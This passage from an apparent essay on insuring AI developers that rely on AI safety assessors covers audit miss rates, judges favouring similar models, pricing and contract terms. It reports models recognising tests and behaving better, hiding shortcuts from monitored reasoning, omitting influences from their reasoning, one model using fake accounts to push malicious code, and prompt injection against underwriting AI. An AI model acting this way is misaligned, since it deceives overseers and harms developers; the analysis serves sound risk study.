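An assessor's miss rate depends partly on what it examines. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in half their models by training them on example conversations, and in the other half by training them on invented documents that described the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in about 85% of audits of the models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58%, which implies a rate of about 31% for the models trained on conversations.

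The same assessor could thus have a miss rate of 15% or 69%, depending on how the model it assessed acquired the defect. A developer that doesn't know its model has a defect usually cannot tell an insurer how the defect arose, so an average miss rate across test models may be a poor guide for pricing.

Miss rates also varied between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified a model's exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 out of 64 audits, but its habit of deferring to users in only 17. Adding Petri's summaries changed these results to 37 and 41. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which probably explains why they were a poor guide to some other behaviours. Running both kinds of audit might catch more than repeating either, because they tend to miss different behaviours.

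Assessments can also become outdated when new models are released. Anthropic concluded that its pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4 also applied to Claude Opus 4.1, a close successor, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which already existed when the company finished the report in October 2025. An insurer that had priced a one-year policy on the assessment could have found it out of date before the policy began.

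### Judges that favour similar models

A developer may use one of its own models to judge another, which could be a problem if models are lenient towards themselves. Researchers had already found that AI judges favour their own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether judges also favour models that resemble them.

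Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult exam questions in their own words. Nine AI judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided an independent measure of each model's accuracy and of how similar its answers were to each judge's.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the models' accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It tended to be weaker for larger judges.

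One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the judge's miss rate, if a wrong answer marked correct counts as a missed defect. If the models were as accurate in their own words as in multiple choice, 59 of every 100 answers from the smaller Qwen model were wrong. The judge accepted 71 of every 100, including at least 30 wrong ones, so it missed at least 51% of the errors. The same calculation for Llama gives at least 33%. The true miss rates were probably higher, because a model can't guess from a list of options when it answers in its own words.

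An underwriter who tested an assessor on other companies' models could therefore underestimate how much the assessor would miss in a model from its own family. Choosing an assessor from a different company would help only if the two companies' models made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that assessors favoured any model that made mistakes similar to their own, even if it came from another family.

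Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes a test of whether Claude prefers itself and Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews may catch errors that people overlooked, but they aren't independent evidence, so an insurer should not count them as a second opinion.

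### How often assessors make the same mistakes

A second assessor is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, researchers can use a statistic called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance matters because two highly accurate models will usually both be right, even if they have nothing in common.

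Suppose two assessors examine the same 1,000 defective systems, and each misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time by chance, since both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. The second assessor adds less the more their mistakes overlap.

| Relationship between their mistakes | Defects that both miss | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 0 |
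| Partly shared | 60 | 0.56 |
| Identical | 100 | 1 |

In the middle row, the second assessor reduces the number of missed defects from 100 to 60. A developer that assumed independence would think the number had fallen to 10.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for the models' confidence. For a simple pass or fail, their measure gives the same result as error consistency. They used it to compare leading models and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

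If assessors follow the same pattern, each could miss fewer defects even as more defects got past both assessors in a pair. For example, each might at first miss 10% of defects, with a fifth of those misses shared, so 2% of defects would get past both. If each later missed 4%, but three-quarters of those misses were shared, 3% would get past both. An insurer would see fewer losses from each assessor, but a larger share of those losses would occur together.

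The study is from early 2025 and used questions with known answers. Today's models are much more capable, and their errors may overlap more or less than those of the models Goel and colleagues studied. Safety judgments could also differ from exam questions. An insurer could measure the overlap directly by giving several assessors the same planted defects and comparing their misses. The insurer would need each assessor's result on each defect, because two assessors with identical average scores may have missed the same defects or completely different ones.

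### Targets that recognise a test

A low rate of bad behaviour in an audit is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of real conversations, but recognises four-fifths of tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate would be 0.2%, and running more of the same tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

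In about 5% of its automated audit conversations, Anthropic found clear written signs that Opus 4 suspected it was being tested. There was usually an obvious clue, such as the model being given more power than anyone would give a language model. Anthropic saw little change in the model's behaviour in those conversations. It argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to recognise every test and behave well in all of them without revealing that it was doing so.

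That argument gets weaker as models improve. While outsiders were still reviewing the report, Anthropic saw warning signs that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 could recognise tests. In its system card for Opus 4.8, it describes "concerning hints" of the same problem and a tendency for the model to reason about how its answers would be graded, although these appeared to affect behaviour only modestly. The company no longer relies only on what the model writes. It also tried suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and reported preliminary evidence that the model can take a grader into account without mentioning it. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

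Good test results can be hard to interpret. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about why. Training may have made the newer models safer, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. An underwriter might offer a discount in the first case but not the second, and couldn't tell which was true from the test scores alone.

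Models may also learn to pass tests without anybody intending it. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks but that outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. She thinks there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control.

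### Written reasoning that omits what happened

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an assessor more to examine than the answer alone. In one test in Anthropic's pilot report, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful task secretly while working on a harmless one. When it wrote out its reasoning, it always mentioned the harmful task, which made it easy to catch.

But written reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic also found that Opus 4 often left out information that had influenced its behaviour. Some of the company's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic's staff had miscommunicated about this and had not fully understood the weakness in the evidence, which became clear only when METR, an outside reviewer, asked questions. The company changed its practice for later models.

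*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An assessor that read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though its miss rate for shortcuts had more than tripled. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. An underwriter could ask a developer whether it follows the same policy and whether its assessor also checks what the model did.

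Written reasoning may still be useful when a developer has trained the model carefully. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8's reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. This finding covers only one model, so an insurer couldn't assume it holds for a competitor's model or the next version of Claude.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

An insurer deciding how much to trust a developer's safety evidence would be in a similar position to METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports from outside. METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, about the risks of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

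*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this more on the limits of the models' abilities than on safeguards or training meant to make the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

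Their reason for agreeing matters to an insurer, since a model that is safe only because it can't do serious harm may stop being safe when it improves. A policy based on that reasoning should end, or at least return to the underwriter, when the developer releases a more capable model.

The METR reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a developer's reports conclude that risk is low 90% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high. An underwriter who first put the chance of high risk at 20% would still put it at about 16% after reading a favourable report. A careful, honest report can therefore be weak evidence of low risk if its methods would usually lead to the same conclusion even if risk were high.

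Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples in the internal version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and an insurer with only the public version would not have seen those examples.

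The reports also do not give the numerical probabilities that an actuary would want. In 2025 Anthropic said that it did not understand the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on a precise probability. Its August 2026 report instead uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and bases its conclusion only partly on audits, drawing also on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the current ones. An underwriter can use such a report to judge whether a developer is careful, but would have to estimate the probabilities independently.

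### Whether people would do better

Whether an AI assessor is safer than the people it replaces depends partly on the task. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, and 77 to read only the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan. A team of ten could read about 13% of the flagged transcripts in a year, so it would miss most incidents, and an AI reviewer that missed half of them would do much better.

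The comparison is less clear for decisions about whether to release a model. The human alternative there is a team of experts who can spend weeks on one system, investigate anything odd and use AI tools themselves. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described as its most capable generally available model at the time, still made mistakes that matter in such work. Its system card gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. With some overlap, it made something up in two, skipped an easy check that would have helped in two, and ignored a correction in three. These examples don't show how often the model or people make such mistakes.

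Little published evidence compares human and AI assessors on the same safety judgments. AuditBench would be well suited to such a comparison. Its models are publicly available, and in the basic version of the test the AI investigator has the same chat tools as a person. Researchers could give people the same models and a similar amount of time, and include some models without planted defects to measure false alarms.

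They should also record which defects the AI and the human reviewers each miss. Suppose the AI misses 42 out of 100 defects and the reviewers miss 60. If their mistakes were independent, only about 25 defects would escape both. A developer that had to choose one could reasonably choose the AI, but dismissing the reviewers would let about 17 more defects through. Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used weaker models to teach stronger ones. The stronger model improved more when its teacher was less like it, presumably because the teacher had knowledge that it lacked. Human reviewers could likewise be worth keeping after AI assessors surpass them, as long as they still catch defects that the AI misses.

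## Pricing and policing reliance on an AI assessor

To price a policy for a developer that relies on an AI assessor, an insurer must estimate the assessor's miss rate, how often defects arise, how much harm each one causes and how many other customers could suffer from the same mistake. Once it has sold the policy, it needs contract terms that keep the developer careful and some way to tell whether the developer is obeying them.

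### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for pricing insurance on AI agents, which an underwriter could adapt to AI assessors:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The expected loss is the product of the first three factors. Insurers can estimate severity, the cost of an incident, from past AI incidents and from similar accidents without AI, since bad financial advice, for example, costs a client much the same whether a person or an AI gave it. Red teaming helps show how bad the worst incidents could be.

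Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Until insurers have enough claims to calculate it, Trout and colleagues would run the system on realistic tasks and count its failures. Exposure is the amount of use, which insurers usually infer from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would prefer a direct count, like the driving data that some motor insurers collect from commercial vehicles. For an AI assessor, the unit of use could be one release decision.

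The next three factors raise the price when they are above 1, the average, and lower it when they are below 1. System specifications are features that tend to go with higher or lower risk, such as the strength of a system's safeguards, even if nobody can calculate their exact effect. Trout and colleagues mention that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. The sector matters because the same mistake can do more damage in a brokerage than in a warehouse. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for accumulation risk.

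The profit margin is the share of the premium that the insurer hopes to keep. If the factors above the line come to $9 million and the margin is 10%, the premium is $10 million. The formula has no term for expenses, which could be large if the insurer has to inspect its customers. American boiler insurers once spent 41% of their premiums on inspection. If AI inspection took 40% of the premium, the same policy would cost $18 million.

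Reliance on an AI assessor could affect the probability, the system specifications and the accumulation loading, so an underwriter has to avoid counting it twice. For example, if the insurer measured failures while human reviewers were in place, it shouldn't give a further discount for having them.

### A developer that replaces its reviewers

In this invented example, a developer makes 100 releases a year, and 2% of them contain a defect that causes $50 million of harm if nobody catches it. The developer's human reviewers miss 20% of these defects, so the probability of a loss is 0.4% per release and the expected loss is $20 million a year. A real insurer would probably turn away a customer that expected a $50 million loss every two or three years, but the round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

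The developer now wants to replace its reviewers with an AI assessor, which missed three of 30 planted defects in a test. If the assessor's true miss rate is 10%, the expected loss falls to $10 million, so the developer asks the insurer to halve its premium.

Thirty defects are too few to justify a discount, so the insurer has good reason to withhold one until it sees more evidence. The 95% confidence interval, the range of miss rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 2% to 27%. At 27%, the expected loss would be $27 million, more than with the human reviewers. An assessor no better than those reviewers would miss three or fewer of the 30 defects about one time in eight.

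If the insurer knew that this was the only test, the developer could fairly object that the premium should reflect the average loss, not a pessimistic one. But if the developer had tried five assessors, each with a true miss rate of 20%, the chance that at least one would miss three or fewer is about 48%, and the developer would naturally show the insurer that result. The insurer should ask to see every test, or agree on the assessor before the test begins. The winner's curse applies here too, because a less careful rival might accept the $10 million estimate and win the customer.

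A larger test narrows the range.

| Test result | Best estimate of miss rate | Upper end of 95% interval | Expected yearly loss at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 missed out of 30 | 10% | 27% | $27 million |
| 30 missed out of 300 | 10% | 14% | $14 million |
| 0 missed out of 300 | 0% | About 1% | About $1 million |

Thirty misses out of 300 would justify a discount, and zero misses a very large one. Even with thirty misses, the upper end of the range is well below $20 million.

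The figure for the human reviewers needs testing too. If it came from six misses out of 30, its interval would run from about 8% to 39%. Testing the reviewers and the assessor on the same defects would make the comparison fairer.

These estimates all assume that planted defects resemble real ones. Suppose a fifth of real defects are of kinds that nobody thought to plant, and the assessor misses half of those. Even if it misses only 1% of the others, its overall miss rate is about 11%, and the expected loss is about $11 million instead of $1 million. Planting another thousand familiar defects wouldn't reveal the problem. The risk is realistic, because in AuditBench the investigator's miss rate was several times higher for defects planted by one method than for those planted by another. An insurer with many customers could reduce the risk by planting copies of defects from their past accidents.

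### Fifty customers and one assessor

Suppose an insurer has fifty customers, each with a 2% chance every year of a $50 million loss. It would pay $50 million a year on average, whether or not the losses are connected. But the amount it needs for a bad year depends heavily on how many assessors its customers use.

| Source of the losses | Average yearly cost | Cost the insurer stays within in 99 years out of 100 | Accumulation loading |
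|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty independent failures | $50 million | $200 million | 1.3 |
| Five independent assessors, each used by ten customers | $50 million | $500 million | 1.9 |
| One assessor used by all fifty | $50 million | $2.5 billion | 5.9 |

In the first row, the insurer has more than four losses in only about one year in 300. In the last row, it pays nothing in 98% of years and $2.5 billion in the other 2%.

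The loadings assume that the insurer can always cover the bad year in the third column. Premiums supply the first $50 million, and investors supply the rest for a 10% annual return, which would be $15 million in the first row and $245 million in the last. Ignoring other costs, each customer would pay $1.3 million for cover if the failures were independent and $5.9 million if all customers shared an assessor.

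Customers may find that hard to accept, since each customer's own risk is the same in every row. A rival with only one customer using the popular assessor could charge that customer much less. Competition would therefore tend to spread the assessor's users among many insurers. That would protect each insurer, but a reinsurer that covers all of them could still bear the combined losses.

The insurer could instead encourage its customers to use different assessors. Suppose it persuades half of the fifty to switch to a second, unrelated assessor that is slightly worse, with a 3% yearly chance of failing them all. A bad year then costs $1.25 billion instead of $2.5 billion, but the average yearly cost rises from $50 million to $62.5 million. More people get hurt on average, although the insurer is less likely to go bankrupt. The insurer and the public may therefore benefit from different amounts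 of variety among assessors.

Trout and colleagues consider accumulation the most uncertain part of the price. They think the risk is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change quickly. Past claims would be little help in noticing the change, because an insurer whose customers all shared one assessor would have an even chance of going 34 years without a claim.

### Disclosing who made each judgment

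An insurer can't charge for a developer's deferral to AI unless it knows about it, so the contract should require the developer to say which safety judgments it leaves to AI. A dispute over cyber insurance shows why a simple question isn't enough. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes an application in which an American electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, allegedly said that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. After criminals attacked the company in May 2022, its insurer, Travelers, found that the company used it only on its firewall and not on its servers.

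Three months later the two sides asked a court to cancel the policy from its beginning. According to Insurance Journal (2022), they agreed that it would cover nobody for any past, present or future claim.

If an insurer asked "Does a person review your AI safety assessments?", a developer could say yes even if a person reviewed only one product in ten. The insurer would learn more by asking, for each release, who judged its safety, what evidence that person examined and whether they had already seen the AI assessor's verdict.

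Insurers may already have the right to check the answers. The Insurance Services Office's *Common Policy Conditions* (1998), a set of standard terms for American policies, lets an insurer examine a customer's books and records that relate to the policy at any time during the policy and for up to three years afterwards. A policy could state that these include the assessor's logs and the reviewers' notes. If a reviewer's reasons repeat the assessor's wording, or the two have agreed on a thousand difficult cases in a row, the review was probably not independent.

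A reviewer could still defeat this term by pasting the evidence into a chatbot on her own phone and copying out the answer, perhaps without her employer's knowledge. Cancelling the policy after an accident would punish the developer, but it would also leave injured people with only the developer to pay them. For liability insurance, it might be better for the insurer to pay them and then recover what it can from the developer.

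### Planted-defect audits and human sampling

A planted-defect audit measures the miss rate directly if the assessor works the same way during the audit as it does in normal use. A developer could use the assessor's most thorough setting for the audit and a cheaper one the rest of the time, or train the assessor on defects from earlier audits. The insurer should therefore write new defects for each audit and mix them in with ordinary releases, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the public.

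That requires a lot of access to the developer's systems, which creates security risks and extra work. Trout and colleagues think insurers should charge meaningfully lower premiums to customers that grant deeper access. The discount has to be large enough to outweigh the chance of a bad result, or only developers confident in their assessors will agree. Even then, the insurer would learn something from the refusals and could charge those developers more.

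Human sampling, in which an engineer independently judges some of the releases, is a poor way to measure the miss rate for rare defects. If the assessor in the example misses 10% of defects, it passes one about every five years. An engineer who rechecked a random tenth of releases would encounter one of those missed defects about once every fifty years.

Rechecking is more useful for preventing losses than for measuring them. If engineers rechecked every release and missed 20% of the defects the assessor had passed, the expected loss would fall from $10 million to $2 million. Rechecking a random tenth of releases would reduce it by only about $800,000. If the developer could identify in advance the 20 releases capable of serious harm, rechecking only those would prevent nearly as much loss as rechecking all 100.

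The insurer can see which releases the engineers rechecked and how often they disagreed with the assessor, but not how hard they thought. A developer that chose its own sample could pick easy cases, so the insurer should choose the sample. The engineers should also record their conclusions before seeing the assessor's. Leung and colleagues followed a similar rule in their research, where AI models helped gather evidence and check for consistency. Three people each settled on a classification before reading the consistency reports.

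### Changing the assessor or adding another

An audit result applies only to the assessor that the insurer tested. If the insurer plants 300 defects a year but the developer replaces its assessor every quarter, each version is tested on only 75. A version that missed none of them could still plausibly have a miss rate of about 4%, which corresponds to an expected loss of $4 million a year.

A contract could require the developer to give notice before changing the assessor. If the term is loosely worded, a developer could avoid it by keeping the same model and changing its instructions, its tools or the score a product needs to pass. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, so the contract should treat any of these as a change to the assessor.

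Even the developer may not know about a change, because the supplier of the underlying model might update it without warning. The data that Trout and colleagues want suppliers to share with insurers would reveal new model versions and altered instructions that the developer had missed or concealed.

The notice term could also make developers less safe. If every change suspended their discount until the next audit, they would have a reason to keep an outdated assessor. The insurer could let a new version assess low-risk releases immediately, while people continued to assess all other releases until the new version passed an audit.

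Using two assessors from different developers could reduce both the miss rate and the insurer's accumulation risk. If each misses 10% of defects, the expected loss is $1 million when their mistakes are independent and $6 million when each also misses six of every ten defects that the other misses.

An insurer can't judge from the brand names of two AI assessors how different they are, because both may run on the same underlying model. A developer could also show the second assessor the first one's report, or rerun an assessor that objected until it gave a pass. To prevent this, the contract should require separate evidence files and a record of every run, including those that ended in an objection.

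### Shared losses and suspension of cover

Trout says moral hazard depends mainly on the policy's limits. An insurer could use a form of coinsurance that makes the developer pay 20% of any loss from a release that nobody had independently judged. On a $50 million loss, the developer would pay $10 million.

This term is cheap to enforce because the insurer has to investigate only the release that caused the claim. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Logs made at the time of the release would help the insurer detect a review invented afterwards.

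With the 10% miss rate, if the developer deferred to the AI assessor on every release, it would pay an average of $2 million a year as its share of losses. It would therefore spend up to $2 million on reviews to avoid that cost, even though thorough reviews would prevent $8 million of harm. The insurer would have to offer a larger premium discount to provide the rest of the incentive.

A developer could escape the charge by insuring its 20% elsewhere, so the contract should forbid that. A developer with only $1 million in assets has less to fear from a $10 million charge. An insurer could ask it to deposit the money in advance, but a firm that small might not be able to.

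If an audit shows that an assessor has become unreliable, the insurer will want to act before the next accident. The standard conditions generally require the insurer to give 30 days' notice before cancelling a policy, and the developer in the example makes about eight releases in that time. If the assessor now misses half of all defects, those releases add about $4 million of expected losses.

Boiler insurers solved this problem with a clause that let them suspend cover at once. The Seventh Circuit (1912), a federal appeals court, considered an older version in a policy the Pabst brewery bought in 1908. If an inspector found a dangerous defect and told the brewery, the insurance became void unless the brewery stopped using the boiler "until the defect is thoroughly repaired". The policy also excluded explosions that happened while the load on the safety valve exceeded the limit the inspector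 had approved.

After a failed audit, an AI policy could likewise suspend cover for new releases until people took over the assessor's judgments. It could also limit cover to the uses for which the insurer had tested the assessor, much as the inspector approved a maximum load.

An insurer can see whether a developer has published a new product, but it may not see an update to an existing one or a system used only internally. A developer could also delay the audit that would trigger a suspension, so cover should lapse automatically if the audit is late. Suspending new releases does nothing about defects in products already in use. Withdrawing cover from those products would mostly hurt the people they injured, unless the developer could quickly switch them off or return to an earlier version. Trout and colleagues want insurers to have specialists ready to help with this, as cyber insurers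 already do after an attack.

### Lawsuits over careless inspections

This checking could expose insurers to a new kind of claim. American law usually imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who starts a rescue must take reasonable care. Logue (2015) explains in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* how courts extended this rule to safety inspectors. An insurer that carelessly inspects a customer's premises may owe damages to someone injured there, particularly if the customer relied on the inspection.

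An insurer that inspects what it insures can face a claim larger than the policy limit. In October 1909, three of Pabst's boilers exploded in rapid succession, causing $97,500 of damage. The policy paid at most $50,000 per explosion, and the Seventh Circuit counted the three explosions as one. But it also held that Pabst could sue the insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, for careless inspection, and that the policy limit did not cap that claim. The court ordered a new trial because of errors in how the first one handled evidence.

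An AI insurer could face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it tests one popular assessor carelessly, approves it for fifty customers and sells each a policy with a $50 million limit. The most it could owe under the policies is $2.5 billion, but lawsuits over the test could add claims with no fixed limit. The insurer's own mistake would be another single cause of many losses.

Courts disagree about when an insurer owes this duty. In *Smith v. Allendale Mutual Ins. Co.* (1981), the Supreme Court of Michigan considered two accidents at sites that fire insurers had inspected. A crane operator was badly hurt when he jumped to escape an electrical arc, and an explosion at a feed mill killed three workers and injured three more. Juries had awarded more than $4.5 million in total, but the court ruled for the insurers. It found that they had inspected the sites for their own purposes and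 had not promised the inspections as a service.

The court said that an insurer would owe a duty if it made such a promise, or if its advertising suggested that customers could stop checking for themselves. Hartford had done something similar in the Pabst case, advertising its inspections as "superior even to providing indemnity for a loss". The court's distinction gives insurers a reason to test AI assessors and keep the results to themselves, because openly selling audits would leave them more exposed to lawsuits, even though developers would learn more from open audits.

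Public certificates carry a similar risk. Pennsylvania had authorised Hartford to issue boiler certificates that Philadelphia's chief inspector would accept. In 1883, after a boiler explosion killed a child, the federal Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held in *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* that the company was liable for damage resulting from a negligent inspection and a false certificate. Insurers might be liable in the same way if a government let them certify AI assessors.

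Logue's researchers found 171 reported cases of this kind against insurers in 41 jurisdictions. Most involved workplace injuries, and insurers lost as many of the boiler and machinery cases as they won. Logue found only one case against a product liability insurer, but it closely resembles the situation of a developer that depends on its insurer's audits. A man lost an arm in a hay baler. The manufacturer employed no safety engineers and relied on its insurer, which had reviewed the machine's design, warning labels and manual. In 1990 a federal court in Kansas ruled that the insurer could be liable and that a disclaimer in its policy was void.

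Insurers still use such disclaimers. The Insurance Services Office's standard conditions include the sentence "We do not make safety inspections" and describe any inspection as relating only to insurability and premiums. That disclaimer does not apply to inspections that certify boilers, pressure vessels or lifts under state or local law. Some courts enforce disclaimers, but others refuse when the injured person never agreed to them.

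About twenty American states have laws that limit these lawsuits, or that insurers say limit them. According to Agency Checklists (2014), insurers in Massachusetts have no liability for negligent safety inspections. The article describes a lawsuit between two insurers in which neither seemed to know about the law, so such protection may not always influence how insurers behave.

It is unclear how much the fear of lawsuits discourages insurers from inspecting. Officials at several large insurers told Logue that this fear made them reluctant to get involved in customers' safety decisions, but he says outsiders can't verify this without data that insurers won't share. Boiler insurers provide some evidence against the officials' claim, since they were still spending heavily on inspection around 1940, decades after the Philadelphia and Pabst cases.

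The Michigan court worried that liability would lead to fewer inspections or much higher premiums. It observed that "even a negligent inspector may detect far more hazards than he misses". Logue agrees that the lawsuits serve little purpose if the policy covers all the harm, because the insurer already has enough reason to inspect well. They matter more when the policy limit is low. If the limit is $50 million and an accident would cause $500 million in harm, the policy gives the insurer no reason to prevent the harm above the limit.

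Today's AI policies have low limits compared with the harm a large developer could do, so the argument for holding insurers liable is strong. But the low limits also mean an insurer would risk very large claims for a small premium, so it might prefer not to inspect. A law could protect insurers that followed a published testing standard, such as using a minimum number of new defects in every audit, and leave careless ones open to lawsuits.

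### Underwriters that also rely on AI

Insurers are beginning to use AI in their own decisions. The specialist insurer CFC, which also sells cover for AI losses, says its first underwriting system built on AI agents cut costs tenfold (O'Hanlon, 2026, *CFC's AI-augmented underwriting cuts costs tenfold*). Trout and colleagues recommend using AI agents to help underwrite AI, because thorough examinations by people would cost too much for many smaller customers.

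Justin Camara, who runs CFC's American business, thinks AI should inform underwriting decisions but not make them (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*). That distinction may be as hard to maintain at an insurer as on a developer's safety team. An underwriter who approves the AI's recommendation on every application is deferring to it, even if the decision is formally hers. Paying her to repeat the AI's work would also use up some of the savings from using it.

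If the developer and the insurer both rely on AI, one error could get past both. Suppose the developer's assessor misses 10% of defects, and the insurer's AI misses 30% when it examines the developer's evidence. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, 3% of defects get past both, and the expected loss is $3 million a year. If both run on the same model and miss the same defects, the expected loss could be close to $10 million. An insurer that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would then be charging for less than a third of the risk, despite having a record of its check.

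A dishonest applicant could also try to manipulate the insurer's AI. Leung and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in a document or web page it will read. A developer could hide a sentence in its safety report telling the underwriting system to rate the evidence highly, and a person skimming the report might never see it.

Insurers can test for these weaknesses much as they would test an assessor. They could send their own underwriters invented applications that contain a known flaw, and compare how people and different AI models handle them. Reinsurers have a stronger reason to do this, since they may cover many insurers that use the same underwriting system. They could send one flawed application to all those insurers and count how many offer a policy.

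## Compulsory insurance, the nuclear record and rival proposals

A developer can avoid every check in an insurance contract by not buying insurance. Some scholars would therefore make insurance compulsory for the most advanced AI developers. Their usual model is American nuclear power, where reactor operators have had to carry liability cover since 1957. Insurers' engineers inspect those plants, and the industry's record over the past four decades is good. But its worst accident happened at an insured plant, and a government agency has licensed and inspected the reactors as well.

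### How the nuclear scheme pays for an accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to run reactors without affordable liability insurance, which nobody sold. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry cover, limited their liability and promised government money for larger accidents. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the cover, and their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is still the only one that sells it.

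The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the present amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | ANI's member companies | $500 million per site |
| Charges after an accident | Every reactor operator, whoever caused it | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion for 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | The same operators | 5% more, or about $750 million |
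| Further relief | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first two layers add up to the $15.5 billion described by the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the surcharge brings the total above $16 billion. If an accident cost $10 billion, ANI would pay the first $500 million and operators would owe $100 million for each of their reactors. If it cost $50 billion, compensation for about $34 billion would depend on Congress.

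Operators could pay their share over several years. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for Congress, gives a yearly limit of about $20 million per reactor. The total charge was then $131 million per reactor, so collecting all of it would have taken more than six years.

After a severe accident, victims have to prove only that radioactive material from the plant harmed them, not that anyone was careless. The operator's policy also covers anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government. Lawyers call this channelling, because it directs nearly all claims to one policy. Suppliers therefore do not need to buy their own cover, which would use up money that insurers could otherwise commit to the plant.

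Europe relies more on governments. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from the country concerned and at least €300 million from other member countries. Those minimums come to about a tenth of the American total.

### What the nuclear insurers check

ANI has had too few claims to calculate premiums from past losses, so its underwriters rely mainly on judgment. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating record, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Size and location affect the price most, and both are better indicators of how much damage a release could do than of how carefully the operator runs the plant.

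American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends engineers to visit operators and learn how careful they are. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers gather information for pricing and recommend ways to make accidents less likely. Their findings can raise or lower a premium, by up to about 40% according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues.

That is a weak financial incentive. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 40% difference is worth about $440,000 a year. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time earns about $315 million a year if it sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour. The inspector's recommendations probably matter more because the operator must keep its cover to keep its licence, whereas a nineteenth-century boiler owner could ignore the insurer and keep operating.

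Operators also have a financial interest in one another's safety. About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve. Ten years later the insurers return whatever the industry's claims have not used up, so one careless operator can reduce everyone's refund. In 2018 operators got back 92% of the reserve premiums they had paid in 2008.

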